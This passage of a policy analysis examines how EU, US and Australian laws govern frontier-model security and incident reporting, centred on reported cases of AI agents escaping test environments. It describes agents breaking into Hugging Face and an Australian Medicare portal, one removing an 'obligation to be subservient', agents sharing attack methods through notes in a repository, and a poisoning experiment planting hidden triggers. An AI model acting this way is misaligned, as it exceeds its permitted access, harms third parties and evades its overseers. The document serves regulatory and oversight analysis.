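- multi-factor authentication, and a review at least every six months of who and what can reach the weights
- background checks on people who could read or change the weights
- isolated environments ("sandboxes") that stop a model from copying itself out
- checks of the training data for signs of tampering

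A developer can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective if it explains why. It must report all of this to the AI Office by the time it releases the model, and it can redact the report only where national security law requires it.

The Code lets each developer set its own security goal above the minimum, so two signatories may protect similar models against quite different attackers. It also lets developers judge whether their own expertise is adequate. They need an outside security review only if it is inadequate, which few developers are likely to admit.

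Commitment 6 also exempts any model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download. This makes sense for theft, since a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than a free one, but it makes less sense for tampering. A bank may well run an older, cheaper model, and it would still care if somebody had planted a hidden behaviour in it during training. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, cite an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in models of very different sizes. They argue that such attacks get too little attention compared with theft. An exempt developer still has its general duty under Article 55, but without the Code's list of measures.

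### RAND's five security levels

The Code names one outside yardstick, *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo and colleagues at the US research institute RAND. They identified 38 ways to steal a model's weights and defined five security levels (SL), each by the strongest attacker that a developer at that level should probably be able to stop.

| Level | Attacker it should withstand | Rough scale of the attack |
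|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

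The Code's minimum goal is protection against non-state attackers and insiders, which corresponds roughly to SL3. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, also sets SL3 as the minimum in an example framework it wrote for developers, but security at that level would not stop a determined intelligence service.

There is little public evidence of how secure the leading developers are, and most of it is old. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, wrote that no company then met SL3. In May 2025 Anthropic announced protections meant to stop organised criminals and most insiders, but not state attackers or the most sophisticated insiders. That sounds close to SL3, but it is the company's own description. Studies such as the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) compare companies' published frameworks with the Code's measures,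 but these frameworks describe what companies intend to do, so they don't show whether an attacker could get in.

More recent work suggests that the problem remains. Banerjee and Aarne say that RAND's recommendations have not been fully implemented. Gekker and colleagues consulted experts, who ranked confidential computing, which keeps weights encrypted in hardware even while the model runs, as the field's fourth most important priority. The Code already lists this measure, but only "as appropriate". If the field still has to develop it, some signatories are probably using the flexibility this wording allows.

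### What the Commission can now do

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through outside experts. It can also require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

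For a developer with an annual turnover of €36.5 billion, 3% is about €1.1 billion. That is roughly six times the maximum fine for the same company under DORA, and 1.5 times the maximum under NIS2. For companies with a turnover below €500 million, €15 million is the higher limit, so a developer with a turnover of €100 million could be fined up to 15% of it.

The Commission first used its mildest power, which is to request information. On 29 August it confirmed that it had sent requests to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and more than 30 other developers, according to Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary. The Commission asked how the developers secure their models, whether they allow independent testing, and how they monitor models after release.

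It isn't clear how much more the AI Office can take on. The chairs of the Code's security chapter wanted the office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people, and suggested that the EU recruit technical staff the way the British AI Security Institute does, with higher pay and much faster hiring. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that he still thinks the office lacks resources and political support.

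### The planned investigations

The first serious test of these laws concerns AI agents that escaped their test environments. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, during an internal cybersecurity test. Anthropic reported that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In September Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems after guessing login details that it treated as part of the exercise.

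OpenAI and Anthropic gave the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, Euronews reported in October. The Commission's first round of questions asked whether developers run models in environments the models can't break out of, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which might open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

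Huxiu reports that outside safety experts later found that OpenAI's team had noticed unusual communications during tests in May and let training continue. If this is true, it would help the Commission's case, because the company had a warning that a proper risk assessment should have picked up. But the Commission must first establish that the AI Act applies to such tests.

### Whether the research exemption covers escaped agents

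Two passages of the Act support the companies' position. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market", as the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* shows. Article 2(8) also exempts research, testing and development before release. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, interprets this exemption as covering the training and experiments that come before any deployment, including internal deployment.

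The Commission told Soares that developers' duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the first large training run. The Act's text partly supports this, because Article 55 requires developers to reduce risks that stem from a model's development as well as its sale. Internal use can also count as placing a model on the market. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the usual exception for purely internal processes doesn't cover models with systemic risk. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, concludes that companies can't assume a model is exempt from the Act because it stays in-house.

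Andrš also points out that, according to OpenAI's report, a research model meant only for internal use had the largest confirmed role in the Hugging Face break-in. The break-in happened during a test, and Article 2(8) exempts testing before release. The Commission's argument would be fairly strong if staff had instead been using the model for everyday work.

The exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions". That limit may not apply to OpenAI's test, even though an agent ended up inside Hugging Face's servers, because the Act defines such testing as something a developer does on purpose to gather data, and OpenAI had intended to keep the test contained. On this reading, a developer that carefully plans a real-world test would have more duties than one that causes the same harm by accident. That would be odd, but it may be what the text means.

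The Commission might do better to start with the models that OpenAI and Anthropic already sell. Both companies signed the Code, which requires a risk framework that takes account of models still in development. The Commission could ask whether each company followed its framework, without proving that Article 55 covers every experimental model. Bloomberg's sources suggested a similar approach when they said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

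Even if the Commission wins, its strongest powers are poorly suited to these cases, because withdrawing a model that was never on the market would do little good. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a developer could also say it had shut the model down and moved to another. He suggested measures covering the developer's work more generally, such as limits on internet access until it has fixed the problem. The Commission could still fine the developer.

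### California, New York and Illinois

The US state laws rely more on public disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies in full to "large frontier developers", which are companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations (ten times the EU's threshold) and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they protect unreleased weights from being changed or taken by insiders or outsiders. SB 53 doesn't set a level of protection, and companies can redact details if publishing them would weaken security.

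New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and also applies to large frontier developers with revenue above $500 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). It largely follows the Californian approach but sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. It gives a role to the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks' cybersecurity under Part 500. The department should therefore learn something about both A and the banks that depend on A, though the Act doesn't task it with inspecting developers' security.

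Illinois went furthest with SB 315, signed in July 2026. It is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). The law takes effect at the start of 2027, but the audits don't begin until 2028.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
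| Published framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Protection of weights | Company describes its own measures | Similar to California | Probably similar, with an outside check |
| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | Yearly from 2028 |

Illinois's audit requirement is the most useful addition. Under the other two laws, a company with mediocre security can comply by describing it accurately. An Illinois auditor can check whether the description is true. The standard used in the audit determines whether the auditor can also find the security too weak, and RAND's security levels would be an obvious choice.

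Complying with several of these laws shouldn't take much more work than complying with one. METR (2025) has published a template for a single framework that marks which parts come from the EU's Code and which from SB 53.

### Why most AI service providers fall below the thresholds

Suppose vendor C adapts A's model for banks through fine-tuning, a modest amount of extra training. A smaller developer, D, trains its own model and sells it to hospitals.

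| | Vendor C | Developer D | Developer A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training operations | 10²¹ | 3 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| Yearly revenue | $40 million | $200 million | $40 billion |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Framework duties in the three states | No | No | Yes |

C's training used one ten-thousandth of the computation set as the EU threshold. C also doesn't inherit A's duties by modifying the model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that companies that modify a model become its provider only in exceptional cases. The Commission's guidelines set the cutoff at about a third of the computation used to train the original model, and C used one 500,000th.

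D's duties depend heavily on which threshold a law uses. Article 55 covers D, but its model and revenue are both too small for the American framework duties. If its model were ten times larger, D would have some lighter duties in California, but it still wouldn't have to publish a framework until its revenue passed $500 million.

Leaving out C is sensible because these laws mainly address the theft or misuse of an exceptionally capable model, and C has no such model to steal. But a break-in at C could easily be worse for the bank's customers than one at A, because the assistant runs on C's software and C holds the bank's data and the passwords that let the assistant start payments.

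### When the Cyber Resilience Act applies

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act has no size threshold of this kind. It covers "products with digital elements", meaning most commercial hardware and software that connects to a device or network. A manufacturer must assess the security risks, ship the product without known exploitable vulnerabilities and with secure default settings, and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. Most of these duties apply from 11 December 2027, but since September 2026 manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are using. The maximum fine for breaching the main requirements is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

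Whether the Cyber Resilience Act covers C depends largely on how C delivers the assistant. If C sells software that the bank installs on its own servers, or an app for customers' phones, the Act covers it as a product, along with any of C's online systems that the product needs to work. If bank staff open the assistant in a web browser, C supplies a service rather than a product, so the Act normally doesn't apply. The EU's lawmakers left such services mainly to NIS2, which may or may not cover C.

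C's app sends questions to A's model, but the model probably isn't part of C's product under the Act, because A designed and runs it independently. C must take care that outside components don't make its product insecure, but it can't inspect A any better than a bank can.

The result is somewhat arbitrary. Two vendors could sell banks the same assistant, connected to the same model and holding the same data, but only the one that also ships an app would have these duties. A vendor could avoid them by moving its whole product into the browser. However, a product that meets the Act's security requirements can also satisfy the cybersecurity part of Article 15, so a vendor of high-risk software shouldn't have to do the same work twice.

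### The FTC and consumer law

The United States has no federal counterpart to these EU laws, but the FTC Act of 1914 prohibits "unfair or deceptive" business practices. The FTC has used it in data security cases for more than 20 years. A practice is deceptive if it involves a misleading claim that matters to customers, such as a company saying it encrypts data when it doesn't. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by its benefits. Neither test depends on the size of a model, so the FTC can investigate C as well as A.

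In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI, in an inquiry it had begun that summer. The FTC asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

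Anthropic's known objection is that the inquiry could bring significant costs and force changes to how it designs its models, as Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Cost isn't a strong argument on its own, because any investigation costs money. The possible design changes are a more serious concern, because a consumer agency with no written standard for AI security could end up making technical decisions about frontier models in a private settlement.

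AI companies could also object that an FTC order is too vague. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order against LabMD, a medical testing company, because it demanded "reasonable" security without specifying what LabMD had to do. Another appeals court had accepted in 2015, in a case against the hotel group Wyndham, that poor data security can be an unfair business practice. The FTC therefore has a good claim to authority over data security, but its orders need to be specific.

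Consumer law also fits some failures much better than others. If A exposes its users' conversations after promising to protect them, the case is straightforward. If A's agent breaks into a company that never bought anything from A, it is harder to say which consumers A has deceived or harmed. The FTC also usually can't fine a company for a first offence of this kind. It typically obtains an order, then seeks penalties if the company breaks it.

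The state laws may make the FTC's work easier. Once A has published a framework describing how it guards its weights, that description is a public claim. If the claim is false and customers relied on it, the FTC could treat it as deception.

### What each kind of law reaches

Of the laws covered here, only those that bind developers directly deal properly with the theft of model weights and with agents that attack third parties. Customers such as banks have little reason to pay to prevent weight theft. Hugging Face couldn't have protected itself through a clause in a customer's contract with OpenAI, but the AI Act might cover OpenAI's conduct whether or not the victim was a customer.

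Rules for customer firms reach suppliers of any size that have a contract with those firms. They also cover decisions that A doesn't make, such as whether an assistant may start payments, which records it can read, and who approves its actions. These decisions matter because a bank could give the assistant far too much access even if A's own security were excellent.

Rules for customers are also the main protection when a service stops. DORA requires a bank to have an exit plan for critical functions, but neither Article 55 nor the state laws require A to keep its service running. Banerjee and Aarne think market incentives largely prevent interruptions, since a developer loses revenue and customers during an outage. That is probably true of ordinary outages, but those incentives don't protect customers when A withdraws a model deliberately or under orders. The Commission can now order a withdrawal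 if it finds a model too dangerous for the EU market.

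## The OpenAI breach of a Medicare portal and who had to be told

Most laws on reporting cyber incidents require the victim to report, which doesn't help when the victim hasn't noticed the incident. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government data portal. The government learned of the breach in September, when OpenAI reported it. No Australian law seems to have required OpenAI to report it, and most of the American and European laws that might cover the same facts wouldn't have either.

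### Three months from breach to announcement

The agent was researching medical spending as part of OpenAI's internal training. It ran on a staff-only model that lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public products, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026). It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics body. It then entered the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website of Services Australia, the agency that administers Medicare.

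The best record of the dates is almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) puts them in order:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team documents the breach, after reviewing "billions" of past runs | 54 |
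| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a vulnerability | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator hear of it | 92 |
| 23 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it in New York | 96 |

OpenAI said the agent had reached aggregate health statistics and file names, but that it had no indication the agent had accessed anyone's personal details (Mitchell, 2026, *Experts urge tighter AI controls after Medicare breach*). The government said the agent had accessed both public and non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). Both accounts can be true, since a file can be confidential without naming patients. OpenAI's email also mentioned parts of the portal's internal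 program files and settings, and said there was no evidence that the agent had deleted data or kept a way back in. Most of this is OpenAI's account of its own model's behaviour, and in late September investigators were still working out the full extent of the breach.

Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to tell the government (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*, 2026). In November he called the incident "completely unacceptable" but described its direct implications as minor, adding that a similar incident elsewhere might be more serious (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026).

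OpenAI largely accepted the criticism. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), a statement dated 28 September, it apologised, admitted that its models had accessed Australian government websites without authorisation, and said it should have handled its response better. It also called the breach a new kind of cyber incident. According to White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, also apologised to a parliamentary committee and described new internal measures.

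### What Australian law required

Australia has several laws on reporting, and none of them fits a company whose software broke into somebody else's system.

The Privacy Act requires an organisation to notify the privacy regulator and the people affected when a breach of personal information it holds is likely to cause serious harm. It must do so as soon as practicable, and has up to 30 days to assess a suspected breach. Services Australia held the data, so it, not OpenAI, would have had any duty to notify. If OpenAI is right that the agent reached no personal details, Services Australia did not have to notify anyone under the Act.

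The Security of Critical Infrastructure Act has much shorter deadlines. The operator of a covered asset must report an incident within 12 hours if it significantly affects an essential service, and within 72 hours if it is less serious. The reports go to the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber security and signals intelligence agency. But the Act generally excludes assets the federal government owns, and the reporting duty falls on the operator in any case. A third law, the Cyber Security Act 2024, requires larger businesses to report ransom payments within 72 hours, but nobody paid one here.

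The government's own security policy directs agencies to report significant cyber incidents to the Signals Directorate. The policy may have applied to Services Australia once its staff knew about the breach, but it didn't apply to OpenAI. A contract couldn't have required OpenAI to report the breach either, because its agent was not working for Services Australia when it entered the portal.

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found both the timing and the method of OpenAI's first disclosure inadequate. It recommended that the government consider compulsory, time-bound reporting for AI companies, which suggests that they did not already have such a duty.

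### The same facts under other laws

Six other reporting laws show roughly how common this gap is. For the three that cover victims, the last column is based on the assumption that the portal belonged to an organisation the law covers.

| Law | Who must report | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Result on these facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | A "critical safety incident", mostly involving death, injury or catastrophic risk | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | California's Office of Emergency Services | Probably no report |
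| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Much the same as in California | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Not yet in force, and probably no report |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of models with systemic risk | A "serious incident" | "Without undue delay", or 2 to 15 days for the first report under the Code of Practice | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Possibly a report from OpenAI |
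| NIS2 | Essential services, many public bodies and some digital suppliers | An incident that severely disrupts their service or considerably harms others, or could do so | Warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 hours, final report a month later | The national cyber authority or response team | At most, a report from the portal's operator |
| DORA | Financial firms | A "major" technology incident | 4 hours after classifying it as major and at most 24 hours after learning of it, with two later reports | The firm's financial supervisor | At most, a report from the bank |
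| CIRCIA | Operators of critical infrastructure | A "substantial" cyber incident or a ransom payment | 72 hours, or 24 hours for a payment | CISA | No duty in June, and only for the operator once the rule applies |

Of the American laws, only SB 53 bound OpenAI in June. It requires developers to report four kinds of incident: tampering with or theft of a model's weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A break-in at a statistics website falls far below that threshold, so OpenAI had nothing to report under the law unless the agent also deceived it in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk.

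If SB 53 had applied, OpenAI would have had to report the breach by 27 August, two weeks before it emailed Services Australia. But the report would have gone to California's emergency services office, which had no duty to pass it on to the Australian government.

The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring a report. Its definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to health or property, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and infringements of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The portal breach probably meets none of these. But the Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed, also gives developers five days to make a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model. Counting from 12 August, the deadline would have been 17 August. OpenAI could reply that this breach wasn't serious, that it happened in Australia, and that the model was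 still in research, which raises the same dispute about exemptions as the Hugging Face break-in. The AI Office also has no clear duty to warn a victim outside the EU.

NIS2 and DORA have the shortest deadlines, but they would have made almost no difference, because those deadlines run from when the victim becomes aware of the incident. Services Australia's staff first saw OpenAI's email on 11 September, so a 24-hour warning would have been due on 12 September at the earliest, 85 days after the breach, and would have been about something OpenAI had already told them.

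CIRCIA, the US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, has the same limit and has been much slower to take effect. Companies have no duty under it until CISA finishes a rule defining which companies are covered and what they must report. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024, missed Congress's October 2025 deadline for the final version, and moved its target to May 2026. Even on that schedule, the duty wouldn't have been in force on 19 June. The proposed rule wouldn't cover a federal health agency anyway, because federal agencies report to CISA under separate instructions, generally within an hour of identifying an incident.

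Some laws also assume that a person meant harm. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, for example, requires manufacturers to give a first warning within 24 hours of learning that a "malicious actor" has exploited a vulnerability in their product. An agent doing research for its developer may not count as a malicious actor, even if it does what a criminal would do.

### OpenAI's 19 published cases

OpenAI does publish some incidents voluntarily. By 16 October it had described 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). It published six of these on 16 September, the first under a new disclosure framework, according to *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026). *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) also describes a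 process the company was introducing for staff to report safety problems internally.

The 19 incidents may have had fewer than 19 victims, since one of the six in September involved an agent removing an "obligation to be subservient", which sounds like a problem with OpenAI's own controls. OpenAI's agents entered the systems of at least two outside organisations that summer, Services Australia and Hugging Face. The true number of organisations is probably higher, because the four cases added in October involved financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of those four as critical, but took months to discover or disclose them.

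The Medicare breach wasn't the only one that took months to become public. Voluntary publication also lets the company decide what counts as an incident and when to describe it. When the six cases appeared on 16 September, Services Australia had confirmed its vulnerability only the day before, and the prime minister's office still hadn't heard of the breach. Information Age reports that government staff were worried OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready.

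### What Australia plans

The government was considering compulsory reporting before the breach became public. On 18 September, a newsletter by cmwlsn (2026), *AI companies would need to report 'rogue' incidents under proposed laws*, mentioned proposed national standards that included a duty to report. The prime minister's office learned of the breach a day later, so the proposal probably wasn't a response to it. A week after that, *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that new AI laws starting in 2027 might include compulsory reporting.

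Albanese firmed up the plan on 10 November, announcing "mandatory" safeguards and a new AI safety regulator. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) presents the regulator as a direct response to the breach. The AI Safety Institute, part of the industry department, would independently assess models. The regulator could penalise companies that refuse these assessments, break their security and safety duties, or don't "rapidly" notify the government of cyber incidents.

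The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of the PM&C review, which are more tentative than the announcement. The recommendation on reporting is to "consider" a duty to report misaligned behaviour (an AI system acting against its developer's intentions) as well as cyber incidents caused by agents. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations create no duty and set no start date. Until parliament passes a law, a developer in OpenAI's position could still legally choose not to report an incident.

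PM&C also criticised the government's response. Agencies had tested procedures for malicious attacks, but the procedures weren't designed to recognise this kind of incident. Officials weren't sure how new it was, so they were slow to consider what it meant for policy. The review calls for technical agencies to share information faster with the National Cyber Security Coordinator. ANAO, the national audit office, had already warned Services Australia about its procedures in an examination of how it managed cyber incidents, and the agency agreed to 10 recommendations.

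A separate proposal would let Services Australia force other organisations to quickly disclose breaches involving government identifiers such as Medicare numbers. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* reports that the agency's own notifiable breaches from malicious or criminal acts rose from 7 in 2022–23 to 82 in 2024–25, mostly because customers gave their details to impostors. The proposed power would also apply to organisations that suffer a breach. It wouldn't have covered OpenAI, whose agent took no identifiers as far as anyone knows.

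### How much a deadline would have helped

News of the breach took 92 days to reach the prime minister's office. OpenAI apparently hadn't noticed the breach for the first 54. Another 29 days passed between the latest date on which its security team documented it and the email to Services Australia, and the last 9 passed inside the government.

A 72-hour deadline from discovery would have cut the 29 days to 3 and the total to 66. That is a real gain, because the vulnerability stayed open the whole time and anyone else could have found it. But a deadline does nothing about the 54 days before OpenAI noticed. It could even make them longer, since a company whose clock starts at discovery has less reason to look. A reporting law would therefore work much better with a duty to monitor agents during training. (OpenAI may have found the breach before 12 August, in which case a deadline would have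 helped more than this.)

The last nine days show that it also matters who receives the notice. OpenAI wrote to an inbox meant for public reports of security flaws, and nobody at the agency saw the email for 35 hours. The email described a vulnerability and offered a briefing, much as an outside researcher would. A law could require developers to notify one government contact staffed day and night, and to say plainly that their own system broke in. This would cost little and could have saved most of a week.

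The best reason to make developers report incidents is that they are often the only ones who know about them. Services Australia learned of the breach from OpenAI. PM&C says developers have the clearest view of how their models behave, and it expects more incidents. A government that receives several reports can also spot a pattern and warn agencies that AI agents have not yet reached.

### The case against early reports

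Early reports are often wrong or incomplete. Two weeks after OpenAI's email, investigators still didn't know exactly what the agent had done, and a report in mid-August might have contained even less. A regulator that acts on a bad report can direct people to the wrong problem. Still, Services Australia confirmed the vulnerability four days after reading the email, without a complete account from OpenAI. To start work, it needed to know which website the agent had entered and roughly how. NIS2's three stages handle this sensibly, because the first warning can be short and the company can correct it later.

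Duplication is a more serious objection. If one agent got into a European hospital and a European bank, the hospital might report under NIS2, the bank under DORA and the developer under the AI Act, each to a different authority and by a different deadline. The US already has dozens of federal reporting rules, and CISA estimated that its own proposed rule would produce about 210,000 reports over 11 years and cost companies and the government $2.6 billion, or roughly $12,000 per report. According to the essay *a harder target*, Australia's Department of Home Affairs conceded in a review that compliance reporting takes scarce cyber staff away from responding to incidents.

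These burdens fall mainly on victims, which may be small and in the middle of an emergency. They are a weaker argument against requiring reports from a few large developers, which have plenty of staff and whose own systems may be working normally. The harder problem for developers is deciding what to report. OpenAI's review covered billions of runs, and reporting every failed attempt, such as the one at the Institute of Health and Welfare, could make the serious cases hard to find. A rule as narrow as SB 53's would miss the Medicare breach. A reasonable rule would require developers to report each successful unauthorised access to somebody else's system and summarise failed attempts periodically.

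Early publication can also expose the victim to further attacks. If OpenAI had described the breach publicly in August, criminals might have found the same vulnerability before Services Australia fixed it. That is a good reason to report privately to the victim and the government first and publish after the repair, but it doesn't justify waiting a month to send the private report.

Companies report less freely if the report can be used against them. CIRCIA bars governments from using a report as the sole basis for regulatory action against the company that filed it, and Australia's Cyber Security Act restricts how regulators may use what victims voluntarily tell the National Cyber Security Coordinator. These protections are easier to justify for victims than for the company that caused the breach. Several Australian experts wanted OpenAI prosecuted, and Albanese didn't answer directly when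 reporters asked whether it had escaped charges because it hadn't technically broken the law. The PM&C review suggests a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from causing harm.

A company facing both that offence and a 72-hour reporting deadline would have to give the government the first evidence against itself. Its lawyers would want to check every sentence of the report, and some companies might avoid looking closely at old training runs. One compromise would be to bar prosecutors from using the report as evidence but punish late reports heavily. Prosecutors would then have to build their case from the company's logs, so the new regulator would need a legal right to see them.

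## The June 2026 US executive order and the Gold Eagle clearinghouse

On 2 June 2026, 17 days before an OpenAI agent got into the Australian Medicare portal, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. It invites model developers to let the US government test their most capable models before release. It also sets up a clearinghouse, since named Gold Eagle, through which the government and companies are meant to find and fix software vulnerabilities together. Both are voluntary. The order can therefore cover developer A, which US rules for banks and utilities mostly do not, but only if A agrees to take part.

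### From Mythos to the order

In spring 2026 Anthropic had a new model, Claude Mythos, that was very good at finding vulnerabilities. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that Anthropic withheld it from the public over safety concerns. Anthropic gave it to selected organisations so that they could repair their own systems first. Large banks were among the earliest users, according to the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive. OpenAI has a similar group of partners, called Daybreak.

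A model that helps banks find security flaws will also help thieves find them, so it makes sense to give banks access first. But this left a private company choosing which banks and power companies got early access. Axios reported that by early May the White House, which had begun by removing constraints on AI, was preparing to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful models.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, already had agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release. It had completed more than 40 assessments, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews*. Developers sometimes provided versions with weakened safeguards so that testers could probe them more thoroughly.

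An earlier draft of the order asked for 90 days of access. Trump postponed the signing in May because he worried that the policy could weaken America's technological lead, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. Industry had also complained of overregulation, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The version he signed less than two weeks later asks for up to 30 days.

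### What section 3 asks for

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the three-page order, requires agencies in Section 3 to build a classified benchmark, a standard set of tests, for models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic spying and protects the government's most sensitive systems, then consults CISA and others and decides which models are "covered frontier models".

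This designation applies to a model and has little in common with the designation of a company under DORA or the British regime. It puts no duties on the developer. The threshold is also classified, so a bank can't find out from the government whether the model behind its assistant is covered.

The order also asks agencies to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, A could ask whether a model in development counts as covered, give the government access to it, and help choose the "trusted partners" that get it early. Under the order's text, the government could get access 30 days before the model is released to *other trusted partners*. If A planned to give a model to selected banks on 1 October and to everyone on 1 December, the government could have it from 1 September. Many accounts, including JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier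 AI models*, instead describe the access as coming 30 days before public release.

Section 3 ends with a provision that nothing in it authorises a compulsory licence or permit for releasing a model. Elsewhere, the order directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. This help could benefit a small hospital more than the testing, since the hospital would otherwise be among the last to get such a model.

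### What the government learns about a developer

Officials should get a fairly good idea from the testing of what a model can do to a computer system, but they will learn much less about how well A protects itself and its customers.

| Question about developer A | What a review under section 3 offers |
|---|---|
| Can the model find vulnerabilities and attack systems? | A direct answer, since this is what the benchmark measures |
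| Could a thief steal the model from A? | No inspection of A's own security |
| Could A's agents get out of their test environment? | At most a hint, if the model misbehaves during the government's tests |
| Are a bank's records safe on A's servers? | Nothing |
| Will A keep the service running? | Nothing |

The order mentions cybersecurity and insider risk only as conditions on the government's access to the model. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that, during the review, high-security environments would hold the models, detailed logs would record who used them, and "employees" would have limited access. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) takes "employees" to mean the developer's own staff. If that is right, the review would also restrict A's internal use of its model, which most rules don't cover, but only for up to 30 days.

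Those days would also come late in a model's development, because officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. Nolan reports that OpenAI's researchers have traced the Hugging Face break-in to early May, when agents evaluating an unreleased model got stuck on security tasks and began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. The notes grew into a kind of message board where agents shared partial attack methods and divided up the work. A review of the finished model would probably have started after all of this.

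A review of an AI company's model also would not cover the companies it hires. In August, Meta disclosed that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had broken into another company's systems during a security evaluation. According to Nolan, the outside testing company Irregular had misconfigured the test and left the model with internet access.

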